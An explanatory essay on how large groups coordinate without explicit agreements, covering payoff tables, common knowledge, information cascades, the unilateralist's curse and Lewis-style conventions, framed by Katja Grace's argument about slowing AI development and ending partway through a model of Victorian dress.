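# Coordination without agreements: shared reasons, conventions, stigma and decentralised punishment

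## Coordination with and without a prisoners' dilemma

People coordinate, in the broad sense, when many of them do one thing although they might have done another. Sometimes this is brought about by an organiser, a law, or a treaty that governments sign and then police. But much common behaviour has no organiser. Strangers in a lift face the door, and hardly anyone sings on a crowded train. Economists, philosophers and social psychologists offer several explanations. People may draw the same conclusion from the same information, copy one another, or each need to match what the rest are doing. They may also fear what others will say or do to them if they act differently. The differences between these explanations matter when someone asks whether a very large group could hold back from something harmful without first signing an agreement.

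In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts responds to people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone but dismiss the idea of slowing it down, partly because that would mean coordinating the whole world. She thinks their picture of coordination is too narrow. They imagine an explicit, centrally run arrangement that includes every party in the world, and they treat it as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. Everyone would then have to resist temptation at every moment, and only strong treaties or unusual virtue could hold the arrangement together. Grace grants that this kind of coordination sometimes works, citing nuclear non-proliferation, but argues that there are other ways to get people to "coincide in doing one thing when they might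 have done another".

### Grace's four cases

Her first example is eating sand. Almost nobody in any country does it, even though no treaty forbids it, because it is against nearly everyone's interest. The only coordination required is for people to be sane enough to recognise that.

Bestiality is also rare, but for a different reason. Grace writes that some people probably see nothing wrong with it, but so many others do that anyone who engaged in it would risk enormous stigma. Victorian dress, by contrast, carries no moral blame. Grace thinks historic clothes are often more beautiful than modern ones, and that even people who strongly agree with her would not wear them to the shops. They wait for an excuse, such as a costume party. As far as she can tell, they hold back mostly because it is "not done" and would look weird.

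Grace's last case, political correctness, differs from the others. Public discussion has strong norms about what people may say, and Grace doubts that these norms rest on the agreement of a vast majority. She attributes them instead to punishment that nobody directs. Committed proponents shame violators, and other people join in because they fear being punished if they don't. Such a norm could in principle survive with very few sincere believers, since everyone who joins in to protect themselves adds to the pressure on others.

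Grace draws four causes of coordination from these cases: individuals wanting the same thing for correlated reasons, people wanting to do what those around them do, punishment spread through a population, and people thinking a topic through together. No case is devoted to the last cause, but the sand case comes closest because it depends on people keeping a sound shared view of what sand does to them. She adds that none of the four involves a prisoners' dilemma, or an explicit agreement that the parties then have an incentive to break.

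### Three small games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the dilemma with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque. They sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If neither confesses, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

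A payoff measures how much a player likes an outcome, and higher is better. In each cell below, the first number is Tanya's payoff and the second is Cinque's.

| Prisoners' dilemma | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Tanya confesses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is her dominant choice because it is better for her whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to Cinque, so both confess and get 1 each, when silence would have given them 2 each. The same problem arises whenever the payoff for defecting alone is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is higher than the payoff for mutual defection, which is higher than the payoff for cooperating alone.

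An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual confession is the only equilibrium in this game. Mutual silence is not one, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by confessing. Promising beforehand to stay silent would not help unless breaking the promise carried a penalty that changed the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each prisoner needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this result.

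In a coordination game, by contrast, a player's best choice depends almost entirely on what the other player does. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store with no plan for where to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls them Liz and Robert and uses a store with four floors, but two floors are enough to show the structure.

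| Pure coordination game | Robert searches floor 1 | Robert searches floor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Liz searches floor 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Liz searches floor 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither player has a dominant choice, and the game has two equilibria, one for each floor. Neither player wants to cheat, but they may fail to choose the same floor. Robert should go to floor 2 only if he expects Liz to go there, and she will go there only if she expects him to. What she expects him to do depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and so on. If both love cappuccino, and each knows that the other does, they will probably meet at the coffee bar.

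In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better for everybody but risky to aim for alone. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, introduces the game through group work that succeeds only if every member contributes. For example, two students, Ana and Ben, share a project that either could drop to do something else.

| Assurance game | Ben pitches in | Ben does other work |
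|---|---|---|
| Ana pitches in | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ana does other work | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben pitches in, Ana does best by pitching in too, since she gets 2 instead of 1. If he leaves, she should leave. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both students prefer the first. Ana's choice depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to pitch in. If she puts that chance at *p*, pitching in is worth 2*p* to her on average and leaving is worth 1, so she should pitch in whenever *p* is above one half. Evidence that Ben will pitch in can therefore lead her to do the same. In the prisoners' dilemma, such evidence would not help, because a player who learns that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

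Punishment can turn the first table, the prisoners' dilemma, into the third, the assurance game. Suppose that a player who cooperates afterwards punishes a defector, by shunning them, say, and that this lowers the defector's payoff by 2. The lone defector then gets 1 instead of 3. If the other payoffs stay the same, which ignores any loss to the person doing the shunning, the result is exactly the assurance game. This raises some doubt about Grace's claim that none of her cases involves a prisoners' dilemma. For stigma and political correctness, the claim may well be true of the payoffs people face once they count the disapproval of others. It could still be false of the payoffs without that disapproval, which may change people's incentives as a treaty would elsewhere.

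The sand example fits none of the three tables. Refraining is a dominant choice, as confessing is for Tanya, but when everyone refrains, everyone gets the best result.

### Everybody knowing, and everybody knowing that everybody knows

What philosophers call common knowledge would settle Liz and Robert's difficulty about layers of expectation. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is stronger than everyone knowing it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mutual knowledge. Suppose each student in a class has heard privately that their instructor, Peter, will be late. Each may think they are the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter told her he would be late again. Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but each student now knows that the others know.

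This extra layer matters in practice, as an old puzzle shows. Some friends have eaten spare ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped themselves clean. Every diner already knew that someone was messy, because each could see at least one messy face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but at the second, both messy diners reach for a napkin.

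Each of the two has reasoned, "If my face were clean, the other messy person would have seen no sauce anywhere, and after the announcement would have wiped their own face at the first ring. They didn't, so I must be messy too." Neither could have reasoned this way before the cook's announcement, because until then each knew that somebody was messy but could not be sure that the other knew it.

The same gap can arise in the assurance game. Ana and Ben may both prefer a finished project, and each may know that the other prefers it, but if Ana suspects that Ben doubts her, she has a reason to leave. A public statement can change what people do without changing anyone's opinion of the matter.

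### Three questions to ask of a common behaviour

An observer can see that everybody follows a practice without knowing why. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) illustrates this with child marriage. Parents in a village may marry their daughters young because they cannot afford to keep them at home, or because they were brought up to do so and the original reason is long forgotten. They may personally believe that morality requires it, or they may not believe this but expect the neighbours to think badly of them if they don't do it. A campaigner would need to know which reason applies. Better incentives might change the minds of parents who are short of money, one family at a time, but parents who worry about what the neighbours think will stop only if the neighbours stop too.

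The distinction underneath is between preferences that depend on what other people do or think and preferences that do not. Three questions bring it out for any common behaviour:

1. Would you still do it if others stopped?
2. Would you still do it if nobody minded?
3. Would you still do it if you rejected the reason given for it?

Driving on the right shows why the first two questions should be asked separately. A driver would switch sides if everyone else did, so the answer to the first is no. But she would keep right even if nobody blamed her for swerving, because she does not want to crash, so the answer to the second is yes. Where the answer to the second is no, people comply partly because others would disapprove if they didn't. *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh*, a study of women's empowerment, accordingly treats sanctions as a key indicator that a social norm is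 present.

In Grace's cases "doing it" mostly means refraining from something, and "others stopping" means that others have begun to eat sand or wear bustles.

| Behaviour | Still, if others stopped? | Still, if nobody minded? | Still, if you rejected the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not eating sand | Yes | Yes | Probably not; someone who thought sand was nourishing might try it |
| Shunning bestiality | Most people, yes | Most people, yes; perhaps not the few who see no wrong in it | Usually yes, for fear of stigma |
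| Not wearing Victorian dress | No | Unclear; some avoid odd looks, others just want to match | Yes; people who find it prettier avoid it anyway |
| Political correctness | Believers yes, many others no | Believers yes, many others no | Often yes, for fear of public shaming |

These answers come from Grace's descriptions and ordinary experience, and someone else might fill in a cell or two differently. A survey would not easily settle the matter. Bicchieri and colleagues warn that in surveys about practices like these, it is hard to get truthful answers and hard to show that the beliefs people report cause their behaviour. For example, someone who avoids something out of fear may well prefer to say they avoid it on principle.

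The last column seems the most informative. Restraint about sand depends entirely on people believing that sand is bad for them, so a sufficiently convincing false rumour could undo it. In the other three cases, the behaviour can outlast the belief, at least for a while and for some people. That makes it sturdier, but a mistaken rule could persist in the same way.

### Is this coordination at all?

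An economist might object that Grace uses "coordination" so broadly that it means very little. In game theory, a coordination problem arises when what I should do depends on what I expect you to do. Victorian dress would qualify, but not eating sand would not, and nor would avoiding bestiality for most people, because they would refrain whatever anyone else did.

The objection is right about the word "coordination", but it does little damage to the argument. Grace wants to know whether a harmful act could become rare without a world agreement. Someone who fears the act cares whether people's behaviour coincides, not whether a theorist would call the cause coordination. The broad usage does have the drawback of listing easy cases and hard ones together as successes. The fact that people don't eat sand is no evidence that they can resist something they want.

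Applying the analogy to AI therefore needs a separate argument. Grace anticipates the complaint that these are "weird examples" with little connection to AI, and she claims only that the same dynamics are potentially relevant. She argues from the sand example that if AI is so dangerous that building it is bad for any individual, then spreading good information could do much to stop people from building it. But a slightly better AI system usually benefits its maker, unlike a mouthful of sand. In the same essay she works through several race games to see how strongly the incentives push people to build. Grace (2026) returned to the theme that April in *An easy coordination problem*, asking what exactly prevents Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from arranging a mutual pause, given that all four have called AI a huge risk. But such a pause would be an explicit deal among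 a few powerful people, close to the picture of coordination she had set out to broaden, and the examples of sand and Victorian dress are little help in judging whether they could reach one.

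## Acting alike for the same reasons

People prefer to leave sand alone whatever they expect others to do or think, so their preference is unconditional. When many people have the same unconditional preference, the result is a shared custom, a common behaviour that each person would continue even if others stopped.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more everyday example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book on social norms. Many people brush their teeth every morning, and an observer could not tell this habit from a norm of fairness by behaviour alone. But Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, so toothbrushing is a shared habit rather than a norm. Whether she follows a norm of fairness does depend on what she expects of others, so she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by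 seniority.

People can't always say whether they would keep doing something if others stopped, because they mostly follow habits and norms without thinking. Bicchieri suggests asking someone who normally tells the truth whether he would still do so if he found that others systematically lied. He may never have considered the question, whereas most people could answer at once about sand.

A shared custom of avoiding an act can last without other support only if the act is bad for each person who does it, by that person's own standards and whatever other people do, and each person realises this. Good information can supply only the realisation. If the act really is bad for each person, informing people is enough to sustain the custom. If it isn't, better information may even encourage them to do it.

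Grace extends the point from sand to inventions. Nobody builds a machine that spreads caviar on roads, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because the machine would be worthless to its owner. She thinks the same is true of any technology that would cost its makers far more than it brought them. People might still build it by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to. She also grants that spreading good information would still leave irrational people and people with unusual values to deal with. Some people, for example, compulsively eat earth, a disorder called pica, and in several parts of the world people eat clay because they think it does them good.

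### Three things called correlated reasoning

Grace attributes cases like sand to people wanting the same thing for "correlated reasons". That phrase could describe three different processes, only one of which is needed here.

Suppose the people in an office with windows see dark clouds, and they all take umbrellas when they leave. They act alike because they have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence. A colleague who works in the basement hasn't seen the sky, but she notices the umbrellas, infers that it will probably rain, and takes one too. She isn't copying the others to fit in, since she would leave her umbrella behind if she learned that theirs were props for a photograph.

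In the remaining process, a person may treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, and let that affect what she does. People don't need to reason this way to decide whether to carry an umbrella or eat sand. Common evidence is enough, because eating sand is bad for a person whatever similar people do.

The stranger idea was devised for the prisoners' dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. Suppose that Tanya and Cinque, the two bank robbers, are twins who reason exactly alike. Tanya knows that any argument that convinces her will also convince Cinque, so they will either both confess or both stay silent. Each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, so Tanya should stay silent.

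The twins needn't be perfect copies. Let *r* be the probability that Cinque does the same as Tanya, whether Tanya stays silent or confesses. If Tanya stays silent, she gets 2 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*r*. If she confesses, she gets 1 with probability *r* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*r*. Silence looks better when *r* is above three quarters.

The main objection is that Tanya's choice has no effect on Cinque's. He may already have decided, and confessing is still her dominant choice, as in the ordinary game. Her silence would be evidence that he stays silent too, but it wouldn't cause him to. Staying silent because of that evidence would be like avoiding the doctor because people who visit doctors tend to be ill. The philosopher David Lewis, who analysed the dilemma between near-copies in 1979, thought confessing was rational for this reason.

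Defenders of superrationality reply that the man at the doctor's is a poor comparison. Cinque's choice comes from the same reasoning as Tanya's, whereas the man's illness doesn't depend on how he reasons about the appointment. Twins who accept the argument for silence get 2 each, compared with 1 each for those who accept the argument for confessing. Lewis's side can answer that the game rewards irrationality, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

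Even if Hofstadter was right about twins, ordinary people probably do not resemble one another closely enough for his argument to apply. He tested the idea on twenty friends, who each chose once whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors earned $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all had cooperated, everyone would have earned $57. A plan for worldwide restraint that relied on superrationality would therefore be fragile.

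### How a group can copy its way into a mistake

The colleague in the basement was sensible to take an umbrella, but inferring things from other people's choices works less well when those people are doing the same. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published an economic model of this problem, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another, which introduced the term "information cascade". A person is in a cascade when earlier people's choices outweigh her own evidence, so that her best choice is the same whatever that evidence is.

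Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, survey thirty years of work on the subject and explain the basic model with a queue of people. Suppose the people are deciding, one at a time, whether to take a new tonic that is equally likely to be good or bad for them. Each person has a private hint about which it is, and the hint is right two times in three. People can see what those ahead of them chose, but not their hints or how they felt afterwards. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a person follows her own hint.

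Ann goes first and has only her own hint, so she takes the tonic if the hint is favourable and refuses it otherwise. Everyone after her can therefore work out her hint from her choice. Suppose she takes the tonic and Bob is next. If his hint is also favourable, he takes it too. If his hint is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ann's, and he follows his own hint and refuses. Bob's choice therefore reveals his hint as well.

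Now suppose that both have taken the tonic and Carol has an unfavourable hint. She knows of two favourable hints and one unfavourable one, so she takes the tonic. She would also have taken it with a favourable hint, so the next person, Dan, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and he takes the tonic too. Everyone after him does the same, so a thousand people may end up taking it because of two hints.

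If Ann and Bob choose differently, their hints cancel, and Carol starts afresh as though she were first in the queue.

| First two hints | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone afterwards chooses correctly |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone afterwards chooses wrongly |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The third person starts afresh |

Each new pair faces the same probabilities until two hints agree, so the chance of a correct cascade is *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the chance that a single hint is right. When *p* is two thirds, this chance is four fifths, and one group in five settles on the wrong choice.

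People in the queue are right 80 percent of the time when they can watch one another, compared with 67 percent when each has only her own hint. If they told each other their hints, a large group would almost certainly get the answer right, but most hints are never revealed. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when hints are barely better than guesses, fewer than four people on average act on their own information before a cascade begins.

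The order of the hints also matters. If the first two are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone takes the tonic, but if the order is reversed, everyone refuses it. Someone who saw either group later would see complete agreement and might mistake it for strong evidence.

The agreement is also easy to upset. Suppose a public report that is only as reliable as one private hint comes out against the tonic. It cancels one of the two favourable hints that everyone was relying on. The next person with an unfavourable hint finds the evidence balanced and refuses, so people's choices start revealing their hints again. This fragility distinguishes a cascade from conformity for its own sake. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note, a wish or pressure to conform would tend to make a practice more stable. They suggest that surgical fashions may rise and fall through cascades, with doctors relying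 on what their colleagues do.

Other versions of the model give more hopeful results. If a few people can have evidence as close to conclusive as you like, somebody will eventually have good enough reason to break with the crowd, and the group will learn the truth. Letting people express degrees of confidence can also help, because a person who takes half a spoonful of the tonic reveals more than one who can only take it or refuse it. But finer choices don't always solve the problem. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line, and the group can still settle on the wrong one. Only one point is correct, and people are paid only for hitting it exactly. Some have no information, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but don't know which.

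### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Six participants each privately saw a draw from one urn without knowing which urn it was, and the draw indicated the correct urn two times in three. They took turns announcing their guesses, and the experimenters paid those who guessed correctly. Cascades formed often.

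Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues reanalysed 45 of these sequences in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. In about 64 percent of them, a cascade formed and lasted to the end, and in another 27 percent one formed and then broke. Participants also followed cascades less often than the theory predicts. They went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own draw contradicted it, and nearly 5 percent of the time even when their draw agreed with it.

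In a sequence of six people, at most four choose after the first two agree, so a cascade that would soon have broken may look permanent. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran sequences of 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each private draw was right either five or six times in nine. A correct guess paid a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. In theory, nearly every sequence should have contained one cascade that lasted to the end. This happened in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people, and in 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. Typically, three or more cascades formed and collapsed in a sequence.

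In 84 percent of cases, the person who broke a cascade had seen a draw that contradicted it, so others had good reason to take notice. The next cascade was correct in more than 21 percent of cases after a wrong one broke, and wrong in less than 6 percent of cases after a correct one broke. Groups therefore tended to improve over time, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong answer.

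This is moderately good news for restraint based on shared information. Real people seem to give their own evidence more weight than they should under the simple theory, and their apparent stubbornness helps the group to learn. But the participants risked little by being stubborn. A wrong guess cost the guesser ninety cents and cost nobody else anything, and there was always another person in the queue who could correct the mistake.

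### When one mistake is enough

Someone who eats sand by mistake hurts only herself, so the custom of not eating sand can survive quite a few mistakes. If everyone has a 5 percent chance of misjudging sand, about 5 percent of people get a stomach ache, whether the population is twenty or twenty million.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider acts that affect everybody as soon as anybody does them. In one of their imagined cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth decides the opposite and releases the particles, cooling the whole planet.

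None of the countries needs to be selfish. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each actor wants what is best for everyone and honestly and independently estimates how much good the act would do. Random errors make some estimates too high and others too low. The actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome, because it goes ahead whatever the others think. The act is therefore taken more often than it should be, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

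Suppose the act would in fact be harmful, and each actor has probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that a given actor refrains is 1 − *p*. If there are *N* actors who judge independently, the probability that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of twenty actors has a 5 percent chance of acting in error, the chance that at least one acts is about 64 percent. With a hundred actors, it is over 99 percent. To bring it down to 5 percent for twenty actors, each one's chance of error would have to fall to about a quarter of one percent.

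If twenty people each have a 5 percent chance of eating sand, the average result is one stomach ache. If the act instead harms all twenty as soon as one of them does it, the average number of people harmed is nearly thirteen. Information good enough to keep sand-eating rare may be nowhere near good enough when one person's act harms everyone. This limits what we can conclude from the absence of a prisoners' dilemma. In this model nobody is tempted to gain at the others' expense, yet the group still does the harmful thing more often than not. The same arithmetic would apply to AI developers who honestly disagree about whether a system is dangerous.

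Bostrom and colleagues give rabbits in Australia as a real example. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. They multiplied enormously and destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision alone was enough to cause this, however many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

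The 64 percent figure holds only if the errors are independent. If all twenty actors rely on the same evidence and reason about it in the same way, their mistakes will overlap. At the extreme, either all of them err or none do, and the chance that anyone acts falls back to 5 percent. Shared evidence can therefore protect a group even if it makes no individual more accurate.

A cascade can also prevent lone mistakes, even though copying stops the group from learning. Suppose the tonic in the queue example is harmful, and one dose taken by anyone would poison everyone. If twenty people each followed their own hint, at least one would almost certainly take it. If they decide in turn and watch one another, everyone will refuse once the first two have refused, which happens four times in nine. That still leaves a terrible five-in-nine chance of disaster, but the risk is much lower than if they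 had each followed their own hint.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. If twenty governments each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, it fails 64 percent of the time. An explicit agreement that needs everyone's consent therefore does not reliably avoid the problem.

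### What might lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious solution is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. In the tonic example, they would tell one another the hints, which would solve the problem. In practice, the actors may not know who the others are, and talking may take a lot of time and effort. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish something that could help a person build a weapon. Even people who have heard the same facts often still disagree.

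Another approach, which requires no conversation, is for someone thinking of acting alone to ask what the act is likely to be worth if everybody else has judged it harmful. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the person who wins is probably the one who overestimated what the item was worth. A careful bidder therefore asks what the item is likely to be worth if hers is the highest bid, and offers less.

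In one version of the model, both the true value of the act and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. But people rarely have a single number for the value of what they are considering, or know how many others are considering it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people often won't be able to do the calculation.

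The last approach lets people keep their own opinions but asks them to defer to the group in what they do, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor might follow existing laws or customs, or call a majority vote among those able to act and respect the result. If a vote is impossible, she might act only if she thinks a majority would have agreed. Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may decide would help. If twenty people each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly choosing to act, the rule lowers the chance of a mistaken action from 64 percent to 5 percent. A majority vote does far better, because the chance that eleven or more of them would make the same mistake is well below one in a million.

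Deference also has drawbacks, and Bostrom and colleagues raise the most serious one themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from people who did things that most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, quotes this concession against them.

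Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who turned out to be wrong, and that earlier societies may have been far too deferential, so that an excess of unilateral action brought them closer to the right amount. Neither reply shows that people today act alone too often. The argument for deference seems most convincing when an act would be hard to undo and many people could do it, as with Austin's rabbits. It is weaker when, as in Ellsberg's case, everyone able to act belongs to the institution whose conduct is in question. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that in such cases the imagined vote might include outsiders, who could well have wanted the papers released.

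## Conventions and what is "not done"

A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, and a different one would have worked too. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so each driver only needs to know which side the others will use. Someone deciding whether to eat sand or take a tonic, by contrast, is trying to get a fact right. Modern dress also looks like a convention, although on Grace's account some people who follow it would rather wear something else.

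### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition of a convention in his book *Convention* (1969). He partly wanted to explain how words could get their meanings by convention. Bertrand Russell had pointed out that people who couldn't yet speak could hardly have met and agreed to call a cow a cow. Lewis therefore wanted a definition that didn't require an agreement, even an unspoken one.

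The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his five clauses. For driving on the right, they come to this:

1. Everyone keeps right. (Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.)
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of what drivers do. Nobody is hoping for a crash.
4. As long as no more than one driver strays, everyone prefers that nobody stray.
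5. There is an alternative, keeping left, that everyone would prefer all drivers to follow if no more than one of them failed to.

Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge.

The fifth clause excludes the practice of not eating sand. If everyone else ate sand, the last person would still prefer not to, so the practice has no alternative that could replace it. The fourth clause excludes mutual confession in the prisoners' dilemma. Tanya confesses when she expects Cinque to, but she would much prefer him to stay silent. Each driver, by contrast, wants to comply and wants the others to comply too.

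Several philosophers find Lewis's definition too strict. Margaret Gilbert imagines a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, which hardly anyone still observes. Lewis would have to say that the convention no longer exists. Gilbert also thinks he leaves out the sense that people *ought* to send the notes. Lewis had argued that people tend to come to see conventions this way, because someone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as her own, and they will reproach or distrust her. Gilbert replies that a tendency isn't enough, since his definition still allows people to follow a convention without thinking that anyone ought to.

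### How one option gets picked

Lewis's clauses describe a convention that already exists, but they don't explain why people settled on one option over another. To explain the choice, he borrowed an idea from Thomas Schelling, who had asked people to name a time and place to meet a friend in New York City without being able to confer. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

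An option can stand out because of its own features, because people have agreed on it, or because they chose it last time. Lewis relied heavily on precedent. The first choice may be an accident, but each repetition makes it more conspicuous, until everyone expects it.

Gilbert objects that even if I notice that Grand Central stands out, I have no reason to go there unless I already expect my friend to go. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks that conventions can arise without focal points. In his models of evolving populations, strategies that do better than average become more common, and simple systems of signals emerge even though nothing marks out one system in advance. Which system emerges depends on the mix of strategies the population happened to start with.

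The economist Robert Sugden argues that people who use the past to coordinate must still agree about what it shows. Suppose two friends have met at the same café every Friday in June. In July, one may expect them to keep meeting there every Friday, while the other thinks of it as something they did in June. Precedent won't bring them together unless they extend the pattern in the same way. Sugden seems right about people, though perhaps not about every evolving population. The problem hardly arises with clothes, because what everybody wore yesterday is by far the most conspicuous guide to what they will wear today.

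### Must a convention be common knowledge?

Lewis requires common knowledge because drivers face the same layers of expectation as Liz and Robert in the department store. The economist Ken Binmore would drop this requirement, and argues that hardly anything can become common knowledge in a large society. The diners with sauce on their faces all heard the cook and saw one another hear him, but millions of motorists keep right without ever having been in a room together.

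Ariel Rubinstein's Email Game, published in 1989, seems at first to favour Lewis, but Binmore replies that its result depends on an unnecessary assumption. In the game, Ana learns that a shared project is worth doing, and her computer emails Ben to tell him. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email is lost. Each email has a small chance of being lost. Rubinstein showed that perfectly rational players would never take part in the project, however many confirmations got through. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it or the reply was lost, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier message, back to the first. Binmore objects to the assumption that machines send the replies. If people choose whether to answer, they can settle on a custom of one message and one reply and then get on with the project.

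Evidence from animals also counts against Lewis's requirement. Captive baboons have formed simple conventions in a colour-matching game played on touch screens. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave the same game to pairs of people, who also formed conventions. They arrived at an arbitrary ranking of the colours that settled which one to choose from any two. Giving people more information delayed the process. It is hard to believe that one baboon knows that another knows that it knows the ranking. A defender of Lewis could deny that baboons have conventions in the full sense, but that would mean the behaviour doesn't require them.

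In *Common Knowledge and Convention*, Sillari (2008) takes a position between Lewis and Binmore. He points out that Lewis's account, properly read, concerns common *reason to believe*. Drivers who see traffic keeping right every day have evidence from which they could work out what others expect, and what others expect them to expect, but they never need to do so. Sillari accepts that common knowledge may belong in a realistic description of human conventions, but denies that a theory of why it is rational to follow them has to include it.

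This weaker requirement seems enough to keep a convention going, but changing one takes more. A person who wants to switch sides of the road needs to know that others will switch at the same moment, which usually takes a public announcement.

### What a traffic light adds

A rule that both drivers at a crossroads should go, or that both should wait, is useless. In this table, each driver prefers to go first, but would rather let the other through than crash or have both keep waiting.

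| Crossroads | Second driver goes | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| First driver waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose independently and neither has priority, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to go with probability two thirds. They then crash or both wait five times in nine, and each gets an average of only 2/3. A traffic light that favours each of them half the time raises the average to 1.5. (A real crash is far worse than a wait, which makes the light even more valuable.)

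When two drivers meet at a traffic light, neither gains by ignoring it. The driver facing red expects the other to go, so she does best to wait, and the driver facing green does best to go because she expects the other to wait. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, in which people base their choices on a signal and no one does better by departing from it while the others follow it.

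Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, proposes defining conventions in this way, but adds the condition that each person wants her intended action to be common knowledge. A driver with a green light wants everybody to know that she is about to go. A goalkeeper facing a penalty doesn't want the kicker to know which way she will dive, so her choice isn't part of a convention even if both players are doing the best they can. Vanderschraaf's definition includes Lewis's conventions and others that depend on a signal. He grants that definitions like his and Lewis's help explain why a convention lasts, but don't fully explain how it begins.

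Dress often works like the crossroads. People wear black to a funeral and swimming costumes on a beach, and the occasion is the signal.

### The price of a bustle

A small model shows how people who would like to wear Victorian dress can all avoid it. Let *g* be what wearing the dress is worth to each person, compared with modern clothes, and let *f* be the share of people wearing it. Looking odd costs *s*(1 − *f*), so the cost is *s* for someone who wears it alone and falls to nothing when everybody does. The net gain from wearing it is

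*g* − *s*(1 − *f*).

Suppose *g* is 2 and *s* is 5.

| Share wearing Victorian dress | Cost of looking odd | Net gain from wearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −3 |
| 30% | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

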